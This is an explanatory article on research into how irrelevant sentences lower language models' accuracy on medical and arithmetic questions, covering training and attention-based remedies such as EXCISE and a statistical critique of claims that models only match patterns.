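Developers can also train a model on examples that contain distractors. Lee and colleagues built a training set, NoisyInstruct, by pairing questions with random documents, random chats or related but unhelpful text, and adding a hint to some of them. They used it to train Qwen3 4B in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate given answers. Reinforcement learning lets it write its own answers and rewards correct ones. The third adds a reward for picking out the helpful information during reasoning.

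| Training | Random documents | Random chats | Related text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.7 | 34.8 | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.2 | 21.7 | 16.7 |
| Reward for correct answers | 38.1 | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| Added reward for finding helpful information | 44.6 | 40.8 | 33.4 |

Each figure is the harmonic mean of the model's scores on eleven tests. The paper lists 55.5 for the last method with random documents, but the harmonic mean of the eleven scores beside it is 44.6.

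Supervised fine-tuning made the model much worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. Rewarding correct answers helped, and the extra reward for finding helpful information added 2 to 6 points. All these scores are for questions with added text, so they don't show whether the training affected accuracy on questions without it.

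These results also don't show whether the gain carries over to new kinds of distractor. NoisyInstruct takes its text from different sources than the test, but both contain the same three kinds of distractor. Yang and colleagues report that training on GSM-DC problems with many distractors helped models on unfamiliar, harder problems, but the same program generated the distractors in both sets. When the training problems had only two to seven steps, accuracy dropped sharply on longer ones.

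The clearest warning about training is Jia and Liang's much older experiment, in which a retrained reading system lost most of its gain when they moved the added sentence and changed its fake answers. Rodionov and colleagues also found that training can correct the length of a model's reasoning without restoring its accuracy.

### Why switching off attention heads fails

Several research groups have tried to reduce distraction by switching off particular attention heads. Hong and colleagues searched for such heads in four models, using the method Niu and colleagues developed for entrainment. They compared switching off the heads with blocking the known distractor, and repeated both tests with added sentences that pointed to the correct option.

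| Intervention | Sentence points to a wrong option | Sentence points to the correct option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.8% | 78.5% |
| Selected heads switched off | 58.8% | 32.9% |
| Added sentence blocked | 64.4% | 65.0% |

A model that ignored the added sentence would score about 65% in both columns, as it does on clean questions. Blocking the sentence brings accuracy very close to that score in both. Switching off the heads makes the model avoid whichever option the sentence mentions, even if that option is right, so this method seems to work in the first column but not in the second. It also lowers average accuracy on clean questions by about 7 points.

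This result doesn't rule out every use of head masks. The search selected heads using only distractors that pointed to wrong options, so nothing in the selection preserved the effect of sentences that support the correct option. It also switched off at least 83 heads per model, whereas Kukreja and colleagues masked about ten intrusion heads and blocked only those heads' attention to the context. But any mask tuned only on misleading sentences needs the same check with helpful ones.

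Blocking a sentence means setting the attention scores from all later words to that sentence to minus infinity, so softmax gives it no weight. Doing this in every layer and head ensures that the sentence can't affect the answer through an intermediate word either. Deleting the sentence from the prompt gives practically the same accuracy, but blocking has the advantage that it leaves the input unchanged and can be partial.

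### How EXCISE finds the sentence

Distractors in real questions aren't marked, so the study's method, EXCISE, looks for a sentence that strongly affects the answer and doesn't fit the rest of the case.

**Influence on the answer.** The model first answers the question normally. Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the scores of its two highest-ranked options. The lead of the top option is

m = ℓ₁ − ℓ₂.

EXCISE then blocks each sentence i of the vignette in turn and measures how much the lead shrinks:

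a_i = m − (ℓ₁⁽ⁱ⁾ − ℓ₂⁽ⁱ⁾),

where ℓ₁⁽ⁱ⁾ and ℓ₂⁽ⁱ⁾ are the scores of the same two options with sentence i blocked. The sentence with the largest a_i becomes the candidate.

**Fit with the case.** The most influential sentence is often a key clinical finding, so EXCISE doesn't block it automatically. The model reads the candidate alone, and then the rest of the vignette alone. For each reading, EXCISE averages the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside one of its layers. It removes the part that nearly all sentences share, which would otherwise make everything look alike, and calculates the cosine similarity c_i between the two results. The discordance of the sentence is

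d_i = −(c_i − c̄) / σ,

where c̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the same similarity for the other sentences. A high value means that the sentence fits the case unusually badly. EXCISE blocks the candidate only if d_i exceeds a threshold, which is 1 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The parrot question shows how the calculation works, here with invented numbers. Suppose that teardrop cells score 5 and smudge cells 4, so the lead is 1. With the parrot sentence blocked, the scores become 3 and 5, and the lead changes to −2. The sentence's influence is therefore 1 − (−2) = 3. Blocking a sentence about the blood test only reduces the lead from 1 to 0.6, an influence of 0.4, so the parrot sentence becomes the candidate. Its similarity to the rest of the case is 0.05, while the other sentences average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Its discordance is

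−(0.05 − 0.30) / 0.10 = 2.5,

which is above the threshold. EXCISE blocks the sentence, and the answer changes to smudge cells, as it did in the actual experiment.

The method relies on the model's hidden states, which usually contain a sign that a distractor is out of place even when it makes the answer wrong. When a distractor turned a right answer wrong, it was the most discordant sentence in 78% to 93% of cases. On clean questions, the most influential sentence was also the most discordant in only 12% to 13% of cases, slightly less than chance.

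Not every model has this signal. In Google's MedGemma 27B, the distractor was the most discordant sentence in only 2% to 17% of questions, which is around or below chance for vignettes of about eight sentences. EXCISE as designed would probably fail on MedGemma 27B, even though MedGemma is a medical model.

### What EXCISE gains and costs

| Model | MEDQA-TD | With EXCISE | Clean questions | With EXCISE |
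| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.7% | 56.4% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.7% | 57.4% | 61.7% | 59.6% |
| Meerkat 8B | 37.7% | 59.2% | 63.0% | 61.5% |

With EXCISE, models gain 16.7 to 22.8 points on questions with a distractor and lose 1.5 to 2.1 points on questions without one. By the formula at the start of this section, EXCISE would improve Llama's overall score if more than 11% of questions contained a distractor this strong. On MedDistractQA, where the distractors are milder, Llama gained only 5.0 points, so the share would have to exceed 30%. The loss can also be larger than on MedQA. Llama lost 4.0 points on 272 questions without distractors from another medical test.

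EXCISE also raises accuracy on MEDQA-TD by 13.5 to 17.3 points when the model writes out its reasoning. However, System 2 Attention did slightly better on Phi-4, with 66.8% against 66.0%, and did not lower accuracy on clean questions. For Llama, System 2 Attention also matched or beat EXCISE on MedDistractQA. EXCISE has the greatest advantage in models that can't write a good extract.

For a vignette of n sentences, EXCISE runs the model 3n + 1 times: once for the original answer, n times to measure influence and 2n times to measure fit. A vignette of about eight sentences needs about 25 runs, which take 0.7 to 0.8 seconds per question. A direct answer takes 0.04 seconds, and System 2 Attention takes 3.2 to 4.2 seconds because it writes the extract word by word.

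EXCISE needs both its check for fit and its influence measure. Without the check for fit, it lowered accuracy on clean questions by 8 to 10 points because it blocked important findings. Without the influence measure, it did about as well as the full method on MEDQA-TD, where there is usually only one odd sentence to find, but it scored 7 to 10 points lower when Hong and colleagues added another off-topic remark.

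Extra remarks also reduce the benefit of EXCISE. With three of them, it blocked the original distractor in only 35% to 64% of the questions where the added text had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. EXCISE can block only one sentence per question, but the transcript of a real consultation may contain dozens of irrelevant sentences.

EXCISE also requires access to the model's attention and hidden states, so outsiders can't apply it to commercial models that they reach over the internet. The published version works only for questions with answer options, and it uses the whole set of test questions to estimate the part that all sentences share. A system that handles patients one at a time would instead need a fixed estimate from earlier questions. With such an estimate, EXCISE kept 79% to 95% of its gain on MEDQA-TD.

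### When the odd detail matters

A sentence that fits badly with the rest of the question and strongly affects the answer may be a distractor, but it may also be an essential clue. An aunt's parrot is irrelevant to a blood disease, but if a patient with fever, cough and a shadow on the chest X-ray has just bought a sick parrot, the bird suggests psittacosis, a lung infection that people catch from birds. The sentence about the parrot would probably look out of place among the symptoms, and it would be the main reason to choose psittacosis over an ordinary pneumonia. EXCISE could therefore block it. It could also block the mention of a job cutting granite in the history of a patient with lung disease.

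Hong and colleagues don't report a separate test on unusual exposures, but their results on clean questions, which had no added distractor, give some idea of the risk. EXCISE blocked a sentence in 19% to 30% of these questions, though most of the blocked sentences weren't decisive. With Llama, the method made 6.4% of the correct answers wrong and 4.7% of the wrong answers correct. On 1,273 questions, that is about 50 answers lost and 23 gained. The net loss of about 27 understates how many answers the method damaged, and the average doesn't show whether questions about rare diseases suffer most.

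Other filters also risk removing information that the model needs. Wu and colleagues compared deleting the statements that the model had judged irrelevant with leaving them in and telling the model to ignore them. Deletion scored 89.2% on the two-step problems, against 92.7% for the instruction, because some of the deleted statements were necessary. Weston and Sukhbaatar found instead that keeping the original text did harm when it contained user opinions. Deletion makes sense when the filter is nearly always right, but a filter for patient histories would have to recognise clues that are rare by definition.

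A prompt that narrows the task could also make a model overlook information that is still in its input. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that models given a narrow task omit safety-critical signals they would otherwise report. An instruction to ignore everything irrelevant to the suspected diagnosis might have this effect.

EXCISE would be safer as a warning. It already calculates the answer with and without the suspicious sentence, so a system could show a doctor both answers and the sentence that changed them. The doctor could then judge whether the sentence is relevant, ignoring a parrot that belongs to the patient's aunt but asking more about one that belongs to the patient. On MEDQA-TD, EXCISE intervened in 79% to 94% of the questions where the distractor had led the model to choose the targeted option, but in only 7% to 21% of those that the model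 answered correctly with and without the distractor.

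## Whether the failures show pattern matching rather than understanding

Many of the researchers who measured these failures also offer an explanation. They conclude that language models match questions to patterns from their training data and don't understand them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Someone who understands a question keeps the same answer when an irrelevant detail changes, and changes the answer when a relevant detail changes.
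2. Language models often change their answer after an irrelevant edit, or keep it after a relevant one.
3. Language models therefore match patterns instead of understanding the questions.

The experiments support the second premise for many models, although strong models often ignore plainly unrelated text. The first premise is doubtful because people don't meet its standard either. The conclusion also doesn't follow directly from the premises, since a model's score can fall by chance, because the model reasonably treated a detail as a clue, or because it registered the right information but failed to use it.

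### How strongly researchers draw the conclusion

Bedi and colleagues take the drop in accuracy on NOTA questions as a sign that models rely on familiar answer patterns. The Decoder went further in its headline, describing the models as "just matching patterns".

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude from their arithmetic tests that language models "are not performing formal reasoning". This claim is narrower than saying that the models lack understanding. Formal reasoning means applying explicit rules to symbols regardless of what they stand for, and most people don't do that either when they solve a problem like the one in the tests about how many kiwis Oliver picked.

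Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, tested 77 models to find out whether their medical answers reflect genuine reasoning or "sophisticated pattern matching". Even the best models had difficulty passing 50%. But much of the test consists of questions that fewer than half of an earlier set of systems had answered correctly, so low scores were likely regardless of what caused the errors. Llama 3.3 70B, which scores about 83% on the full MedQA test, scored 16.3% on the 100 MedQA questions in this selection, below the 23.0% of a program that guessed at random.

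Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) make the strongest claim. The subtitle of their paper, *A Peek into Token Bias*, describes language models as "not yet genuine reasoners", and they write that models "primarily rely on token bias for response generation".

### The token-bias experiments

A model has token bias, in this sense, if changing particular words without changing the logic of a problem shifts the model's answers in a predictable direction. Most of the problems that Jiang and colleagues used are modelled on the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. Linda is 31, outspoken and concerned about social justice. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement? The correct answer is the first, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In general,

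P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Choosing the longer option is called the conjunction fallacy.

Jiang and colleagues generated hundreds of new problems of this kind, along with faulty syllogisms such as "All roses are flowers. Some flowers fade quickly. Therefore some roses fade quickly." They then edited the wording and compared the answers with McNemar's test. They tested nine models, all from 2024 or earlier. The table shows how many of GPT-4o's answers changed when it answered directly and when the prompt included three worked examples.

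| Edit | Questions | Right only before / only after the edit | The same, with three worked examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tempting detail in the longer option replaced by an unrelated one | 400 | 5 / 360 | 0 / 1 |
| Celebrity replaced by an unknown person | 100 | 3 / 19 | 0 / 0 |
| "All" and "some" removed or replaced by synonyms | 200 | 24 / 2 | 9 / 0 |
| Statements attributed to well-known news outlets and universities | 200 | 63 / 2 | 46 / 1 |

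In the first row, GPT-4o, given no examples, committed the conjunction fallacy in at least 360 of 400 problems when the extra detail suited the story, and avoided it when the detail didn't. Three examples removed this effect. They helped much less in the last row, where GPT-4o still accepted many faulty arguments when a name like Bloomberg or MIT appeared in them.

The results are less uniform than the conclusion suggests. Jiang and colleagues write that the celebrity test led them to reject every null hypothesis (that the edit had no effect). But their table shows rejections in only 19 of 54 combinations of model and prompt, and in none of the 18 that combined worked examples with a chain of thought. With 100 problems per test, they could have missed small effects. They also report that synonyms of "all" and "some" had an effect in most instances, but the table shows an effect in only 23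 of 54. Adding reputable names hurt GPT-4o but helped some other models. With the names added, Claude 3 Sonnet, answering directly, gained 49 correct answers and lost none.

Another experiment changed the worked example in the prompt from Linda to a man called Bob. Most models then did worse, and Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the famous name. However, Bob's problem also has a different life story and different options, and its correct option comes second instead of first. This change would also affect a model that simply copied the position of the correct option, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the name.

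The statistical test also can't support the word "primarily". It compares each model with a perfectly consistent reasoner whose only errors are random slips. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 95% of 400 problems and a changed name makes it fail on the other 5%. It loses 20 answers and gains none, so McNemar's statistic is

(20 − 0)² / 20 = 20,

far above the threshold of 3.84. The test would reject the hypothesis of a genuine reasoner, although the name had no effect on 380 of the 400 answers. To show that a model relies mainly on particular words, researchers need a large effect as well as a significant one. GPT-4o's results on the tempting details meet that standard, but many of the others don't.

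### Whether people meet the standard

The invariance principle comes from theories of rational choice, where it describes an ideal decision-maker. Tversky and Kahneman showed that real people violate it. In the best-known version of their Linda problem, about 85% of the students chose the longer option. If falling for a tempting detail proves that a model doesn't understand a question, it also proves that most of those students didn't understand theirs.

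Doctors can also be distracted by irrelevant details. In an experiment by the medical education researcher Sílvia Mamede and her colleagues, described in *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, residents (doctors in specialist training) read cases based on real patients with confirmed diagnoses and named the most likely diagnosis in their own words. Some cases contained a "salient distracting feature" at the beginning or end of the text, a finding that strongly suggests one disease but is unrelated to the patient's problem. The residents did significantly worse on these cases than on cases without such a feature.

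These distracting features are real findings in the patient, so they are more plausible than most of the distracting sentences in the model tests. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a resident would be misled by a clearly irrelevant detail, such as an aunt's parrot having teardrop-shaped feathers.

Influences from outside the case can also be misleading. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* describes earlier experiments in which doctors who had recently encountered one disease mistook a later, similar-looking case for it. This is called availability bias, because the wrong diagnosis comes to mind more easily than the right one. A model's tendency to give diagnoses that are common in its training data may have a similar effect.

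The patient's manner matters too. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* reviews a study in which 25 physicians watched videotaped consultations and thought aloud. The researchers varied features such as the patient's command of English, emotional volatility or wrong suggestion about the diagnosis. Physicians were more likely to miss key data when two such features were present. The researchers suggested that the extra features increased the mental load. However, the study was small, and one of the features they varied, an atypical set of symptoms, is medically relevant.

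Experience seems to reduce distraction. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, novice pathologists looked more at parts of an image that stood out but had no diagnostic value, and returned to them nearly three times as often as experts did. Models with more medical knowledge also usually lost less accuracy when irrelevant details were added. The causes may differ, but the similarity means that distraction is compatible with partial expertise.

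Schoolchildren make mistakes like those in the arithmetic tests. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Of 97 pupils, 76 worked out an age from the numbers. They presumably knew that a captain's age doesn't depend on his animals, but they had also learned that a school problem has an answer and that pupils are supposed to use its numbers.

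People also have trouble with negatively worded questions. Guides for exam writers commonly advise against them, or recommend printing "not" in capitals, because candidates overlook the word. But people can do very well on them, as they did on the NeQA questions.

### Comparisons on the same questions

Showing that people also make mistakes doesn't defend the models, because people might make far fewer. Checking this requires giving people and models the same questions before and after the edit. Jia and Liang made this comparison for reading passages. Adding one randomly chosen misleading sentence lowered the average human score by 3.4 points and the average system's score by 28.8. Those systems were much smaller than today's models, but the gap partly supports the first premise. A misleading sentence can affect people who understand a passage, but much less than it affected those systems.

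The evidence in medicine is weaker. Physicians outscored the models on mARC-QA, but its questions have no clean version for comparison, and MedMisBench has no human scores.

Guo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, gave three models and two doctors the same 125 questions from China's qualifying exam in prenatal ultrasound screening. The overall scores didn't differ significantly. The clearest gap in favour of a doctor was on 20 questions based on a patient's story.

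| Test-taker | All 125 questions | 20 patient stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief physician, over 15 years' experience | 89.6% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.6% | 60% |
| Grok 4 | 84.8% | 70% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 84.0% | 60% |
| Attending physician, 5 to 8 years' experience | 80.0% | 65% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that models retrieve knowledge well but aren't ready to reason independently about such cases. But the less experienced doctor scored about the same as the models on the patient stories, so by the same reasoning this conclusion would apply to that doctor too.

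The figures are also very uncertain, because the test used only 20 stories and one doctor at each level. The chief physician answered 19 correctly and Grok 14. Even if the physician got every question right that Grok did, the exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.0625, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Guo and colleagues report that the chief physician differed significantly from every other test-taker, but for Grok that result is possible only with an approximation that doesn't suit so few questions.

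### When the drop may be chance

Some evidence for pattern matching comes from GSM-Symbolic, the arithmetic problems with new names and numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that most models did worse on these than on the original 100 questions. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (*Towards more rigorous evaluations*, 2024) tested whether the differences were larger than chance would produce.

Take Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. It answered 88 of the 100 original questions correctly and averaged 82.1% on the new versions, a fall of 5.9 points. If each answer is an independent trial with success probability *p*, the standard error of a score on *n* questions is

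√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100), or 3.2 points, for the original questions and about 0.5 points for the 5,000 new versions. Together these give a standard error of 3.3 points for the difference, so the fall from 88% to 82.1% is about 1.8 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The 95% interval for the original score, calculated by Ivanova and colleagues' method, runs from about 80% to 93% and includes 82.1%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the original 100 questions, and testing more new versions can't reduce it.

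Ivanova and colleagues found a significant fall in three of the 25 models, a significant rise in one, and no significant difference in the other 21. Some of those 21 may still have been affected, because 100 questions are too few to reliably detect a fall of a few points. When the researchers tested the largest model from each of the seven families together, they found weak evidence of a general fall (p = 0.047). The same test on the smallest model from each family gave p = 0.078.

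Mirzadeh and colleagues also considered it noteworthy that scores varied between the 50 sets of new questions. Chance alone would produce such variation. A model with a 74% chance of answering each question correctly has a standard deviation of

√(0.74 × 0.26 / 100) = 4.4 points,

so most sets should fall between about 65% and 83%. Llama 3 8B's scores ranged from roughly 69% to 81%, slightly less than this simple calculation predicts. A likely reason is that every set uses the same 100 templates, so differences in difficulty between templates don't add to the variation.

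### Harder sums in the new versions

A real fall in accuracy could also have a cause other than memorised questions, such as harder arithmetic. In one original problem, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, 62 toys in total, and the question is how many are balls. The template for new versions picks a total between 100 and 500 and a number of balls between 85 and 200, so it can't produce the original problem, and its sums are harder.

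Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models make mistakes in plain addition, then estimated the chance of getting all three steps of this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini and the template's numbers it is

0.949 × 0.941 × 0.920 = 0.82.

With smaller numbers, closer to those in the original, the figure is 0.87. The difference of about 4.5 points is most of the 5.9-point fall, and it would appear even if the model always chose the right steps. For Llama 3 8B, the difference is only 0.8 points. The estimate covers one template, so it shows only that arithmetic could explain much of the fall for some models.

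Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested the idea on all 100 templates. They ran 20 of the open models again and fitted a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty. Its basic form is

log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* × (1 for a new version, 0 for the original) + *u*,

where *a* is the model's baseline, *b* is the effect of changing the names and numbers, and *u* is the adjustment for the template. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant effect. This is a larger share than Ivanova and colleagues found, probably because they had only total scores and couldn't allow for differences between templates.

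Długosz and colleagues then added a measure of how large the numbers are, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question. The toy problem scores about 5.1 with 31, 8, 9 and 62, and about 7.5 with 60, 40, 50 and 250. After they controlled for this measure, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

The remaining explanations differed from model to model. Phi-2's loss disappeared when the researchers had it write a short program instead of doing the calculations itself, which suggests weak arithmetic. Llama 3 8B often gave no answer when the prompt required an unfamiliar layout. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns, and their loss appeared only with the original prompt, not with reworded examples. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters,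 so the results may not apply to larger ones.

This criticism concerns changed names and numbers, not irrelevant clauses. On GSM-NoOp, Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse than on the original questions. They call these results the most interesting for the debate, but point out that solved examples with the same steps didn't produce a significant improvement in the results they examined. They see this as a difficulty for the pattern-matching view, because copying the pattern of those examples would have been enough to get the right answer.

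### When a detail is a reasonable clue

Exam conventions give test-takers some reason to treat a stray detail as a hint and to expect the correct answer to be among the options. The philosopher Paul Grice described a similar expectation in conversation, where listeners assume that a speaker's remarks are relevant.

Bayes' rule shows how much this can matter. In its odds form,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the detail if A is correct / probability of the detail if B is correct).

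A sentence that is worthless as evidence in a clinic can be strong evidence in an exam. Suppose a student thinks tree pollen is four times as likely as influenza to be the answer, and then reads that the patient's sister had influenza last winter. If exam writers include such a sentence ten times as often when influenza is the answer, the odds change from 4:1 for pollen to 10:4 for influenza, and the student should switch. In a clinic, patients might mention a sister's influenza equally often whatever they have themselves, in which case the odds would stay at 4:1 for pollen.

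This explanation fits GPT-4o's response to the joke about single-stranded DNA and the higher accuracy that Hong and colleagues found when an added sentence pointed to the correct option. It may also partly explain why models tend not to choose NOTA.

Conventions don't explain some other results. Instructions to ignore irrelevant information failed on MedDistractQA. Adding 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare to a mathematics problem lowered the accuracy of several models, though nobody would take that text for a clue. GPT-4o also treated candy carried by an aunt's friend as evidence about the patient's own blood sugar, but even a student who suspected the candy was a hint would have to keep track of whose it was.

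A direct test would put the same irrelevant sentence into an exam question and into a transcript labelled as an ordinary consultation, with the same medical facts and the same final question. If exam conventions cause the errors, models should make far fewer of them on the transcript.

### Knowing something and failing to use it

The argument from errors also assumes that a model lacks any knowledge it fails to apply. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in actual situations, which limited memory and distraction can disrupt. For example, most readers stumble over the grammatical sentence "The patient the doctor the nurse called examined recovered", but they know the rule that produces it, since they understand "The patient the doctor examined recovered".

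In some failures, the models seem to have processed the relevant information but still answered wrongly. In the negation tests by Zhou and colleagues, "not" nearly always shifted the scores in the right direction, but often too little to change the answer. The models that Hong and colleagues studied usually had an internal signal that a distractor was out of place, even when the distractor led them to answer wrongly. Llama 3.3 70B could give the right answer to most MedQA questions without seeing any options, but it missed more than half of them when the correct option was "none of the above".

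In the token-bias study, Jiang and colleagues told GPT-4o only that it was facing a Linda problem about the conjunction fallacy. Of 800 problems, it then got 262 right that it had previously got wrong, and 8 wrong that it had previously got right. The researchers count this against the model because they think a proficient student doesn't need hints. But a student who can solve a problem once the teacher names the relevant rule knows something that a student who stays stuck doesn't. GPT-4o could apply the rule to new stories but failed to recognise when it was needed.

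The model may instead have learned to choose the shorter option in anything called a Linda problem, which requires no grasp of probability. One could test this by using the same label on problems where the longer option is correct. Replacing "and" with "or" creates such a problem, because "a bank teller or a feminist" includes every bank teller and is therefore at least as probable as "a bank teller". A model that understands the rule should choose the longer option there.

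People can also use the distinction to excuse any error as a failure of performance. Anyone who defends a model this way therefore has to show independently that the ability exists and say under what conditions it appears. Internal signals are only partial evidence of the ability, because researchers can often extract information from a model's internal state that the model never uses.

### What each explanation predicts

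"Pattern matching" and "understanding" are too vague to test directly. A method that works for every problem of a certain kind is also a pattern, and doctors rely on learned patterns for much of their work. It is more useful to compare specific explanations of the errors:

- **Memorisation.** The model recalls answers or worked solutions to similar questions. It should do much worse whenever a question departs from the familiar version, and should do best on widely published questions.
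- **Fragile reasoning.** The model has methods that work on new questions, but other text in the prompt can outweigh them. It should cope with new names and numbers, lose most when a distractor resembles the problem, and show internal signs of the right answer even when it fails.
- **Misleading conventions.** The model reasons soundly but treats everything in an exam as if it were there for a purpose. It should lose accuracy only when a detail could pass for a clue, and recover when the setting or the instructions rule that out.

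| Result | Memorisation | Fragile reasoning | Misleading conventions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New names and numbers barely changed GPT-4o's score | Against | For | For |
| Qwen3.5-122B lost as much on a Polish exam without published answers as on one with them | Against | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Models do worse when NOTA replaces the correct option | For | For | For |
| A sentence naming the correct option raises accuracy | No clear prediction | For | For |
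| Telling models to ignore irrelevant text didn't help on medical questions | No clear prediction | For | Against |
| Shakespeare's plays lowered accuracy in mathematics | No clear prediction | For | Against |
| Models often can't recall a fact from its other end | For | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

The NOTA results, which newspapers and researchers often cite as proof of pattern matching, are among the least useful for choosing between these explanations, since all three predict them. Fragile reasoning fits the most rows, but partly because it is the least specific, since almost any mixture of right and wrong answers is compatible with reasoning that sometimes fails. It becomes a proper explanation only when researchers can use it to predict which text will reduce accuracy and by how much, as the work on attention heads tries to do.

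Someone who favours memorisation as the explanation can reply that a model needn't memorise whole questions. It may have learned solution templates, with slots for names and numbers, and a rule that a remark about small or damaged items calls for a subtraction. Such a model would do well on GSM-Symbolic and fail on GSM-NoOp, as GPT-4o did. Correct answers to questions with new numbers are therefore weak evidence of understanding.

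The best evidence against the pattern-matching explanation is that GPT-4o lost only about 7 points when Mirzadeh and colleagues added two clauses that the solution needed. A fixed template for the original problem couldn't handle an extra price band and a discount, so the model must have combined several learned steps in a new way. If a model has learned enough steps and combines them correctly, that is hard to distinguish from having a general method. But GPT-4o's much larger loss on GSM-NoOp shows that it didn't reliably recognise when a step was unnecessary, which is also part of understanding a problem.

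One sentence of instruction may be too little to override habits learned from thousands of exam questions, and even people sometimes fail to ignore a feature they know is irrelevant. This is a fair defense of the conventions explanation, but anyone who accepts it also accepts that the model can't set the convention aside when told to. The explanation then differs little from saying that the model's reasoning is fragile.

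The explanations predict different errors in a hospital. A model that relies on memorised cases would be least reliable with rare diseases and unusual combinations of illnesses. A model whose reasoning is easily disrupted would make more errors with long, cluttered records, especially when they contain another person's symptoms or results. A model misled only by exam conventions should do better with real records than its scores on altered exam questions suggest.
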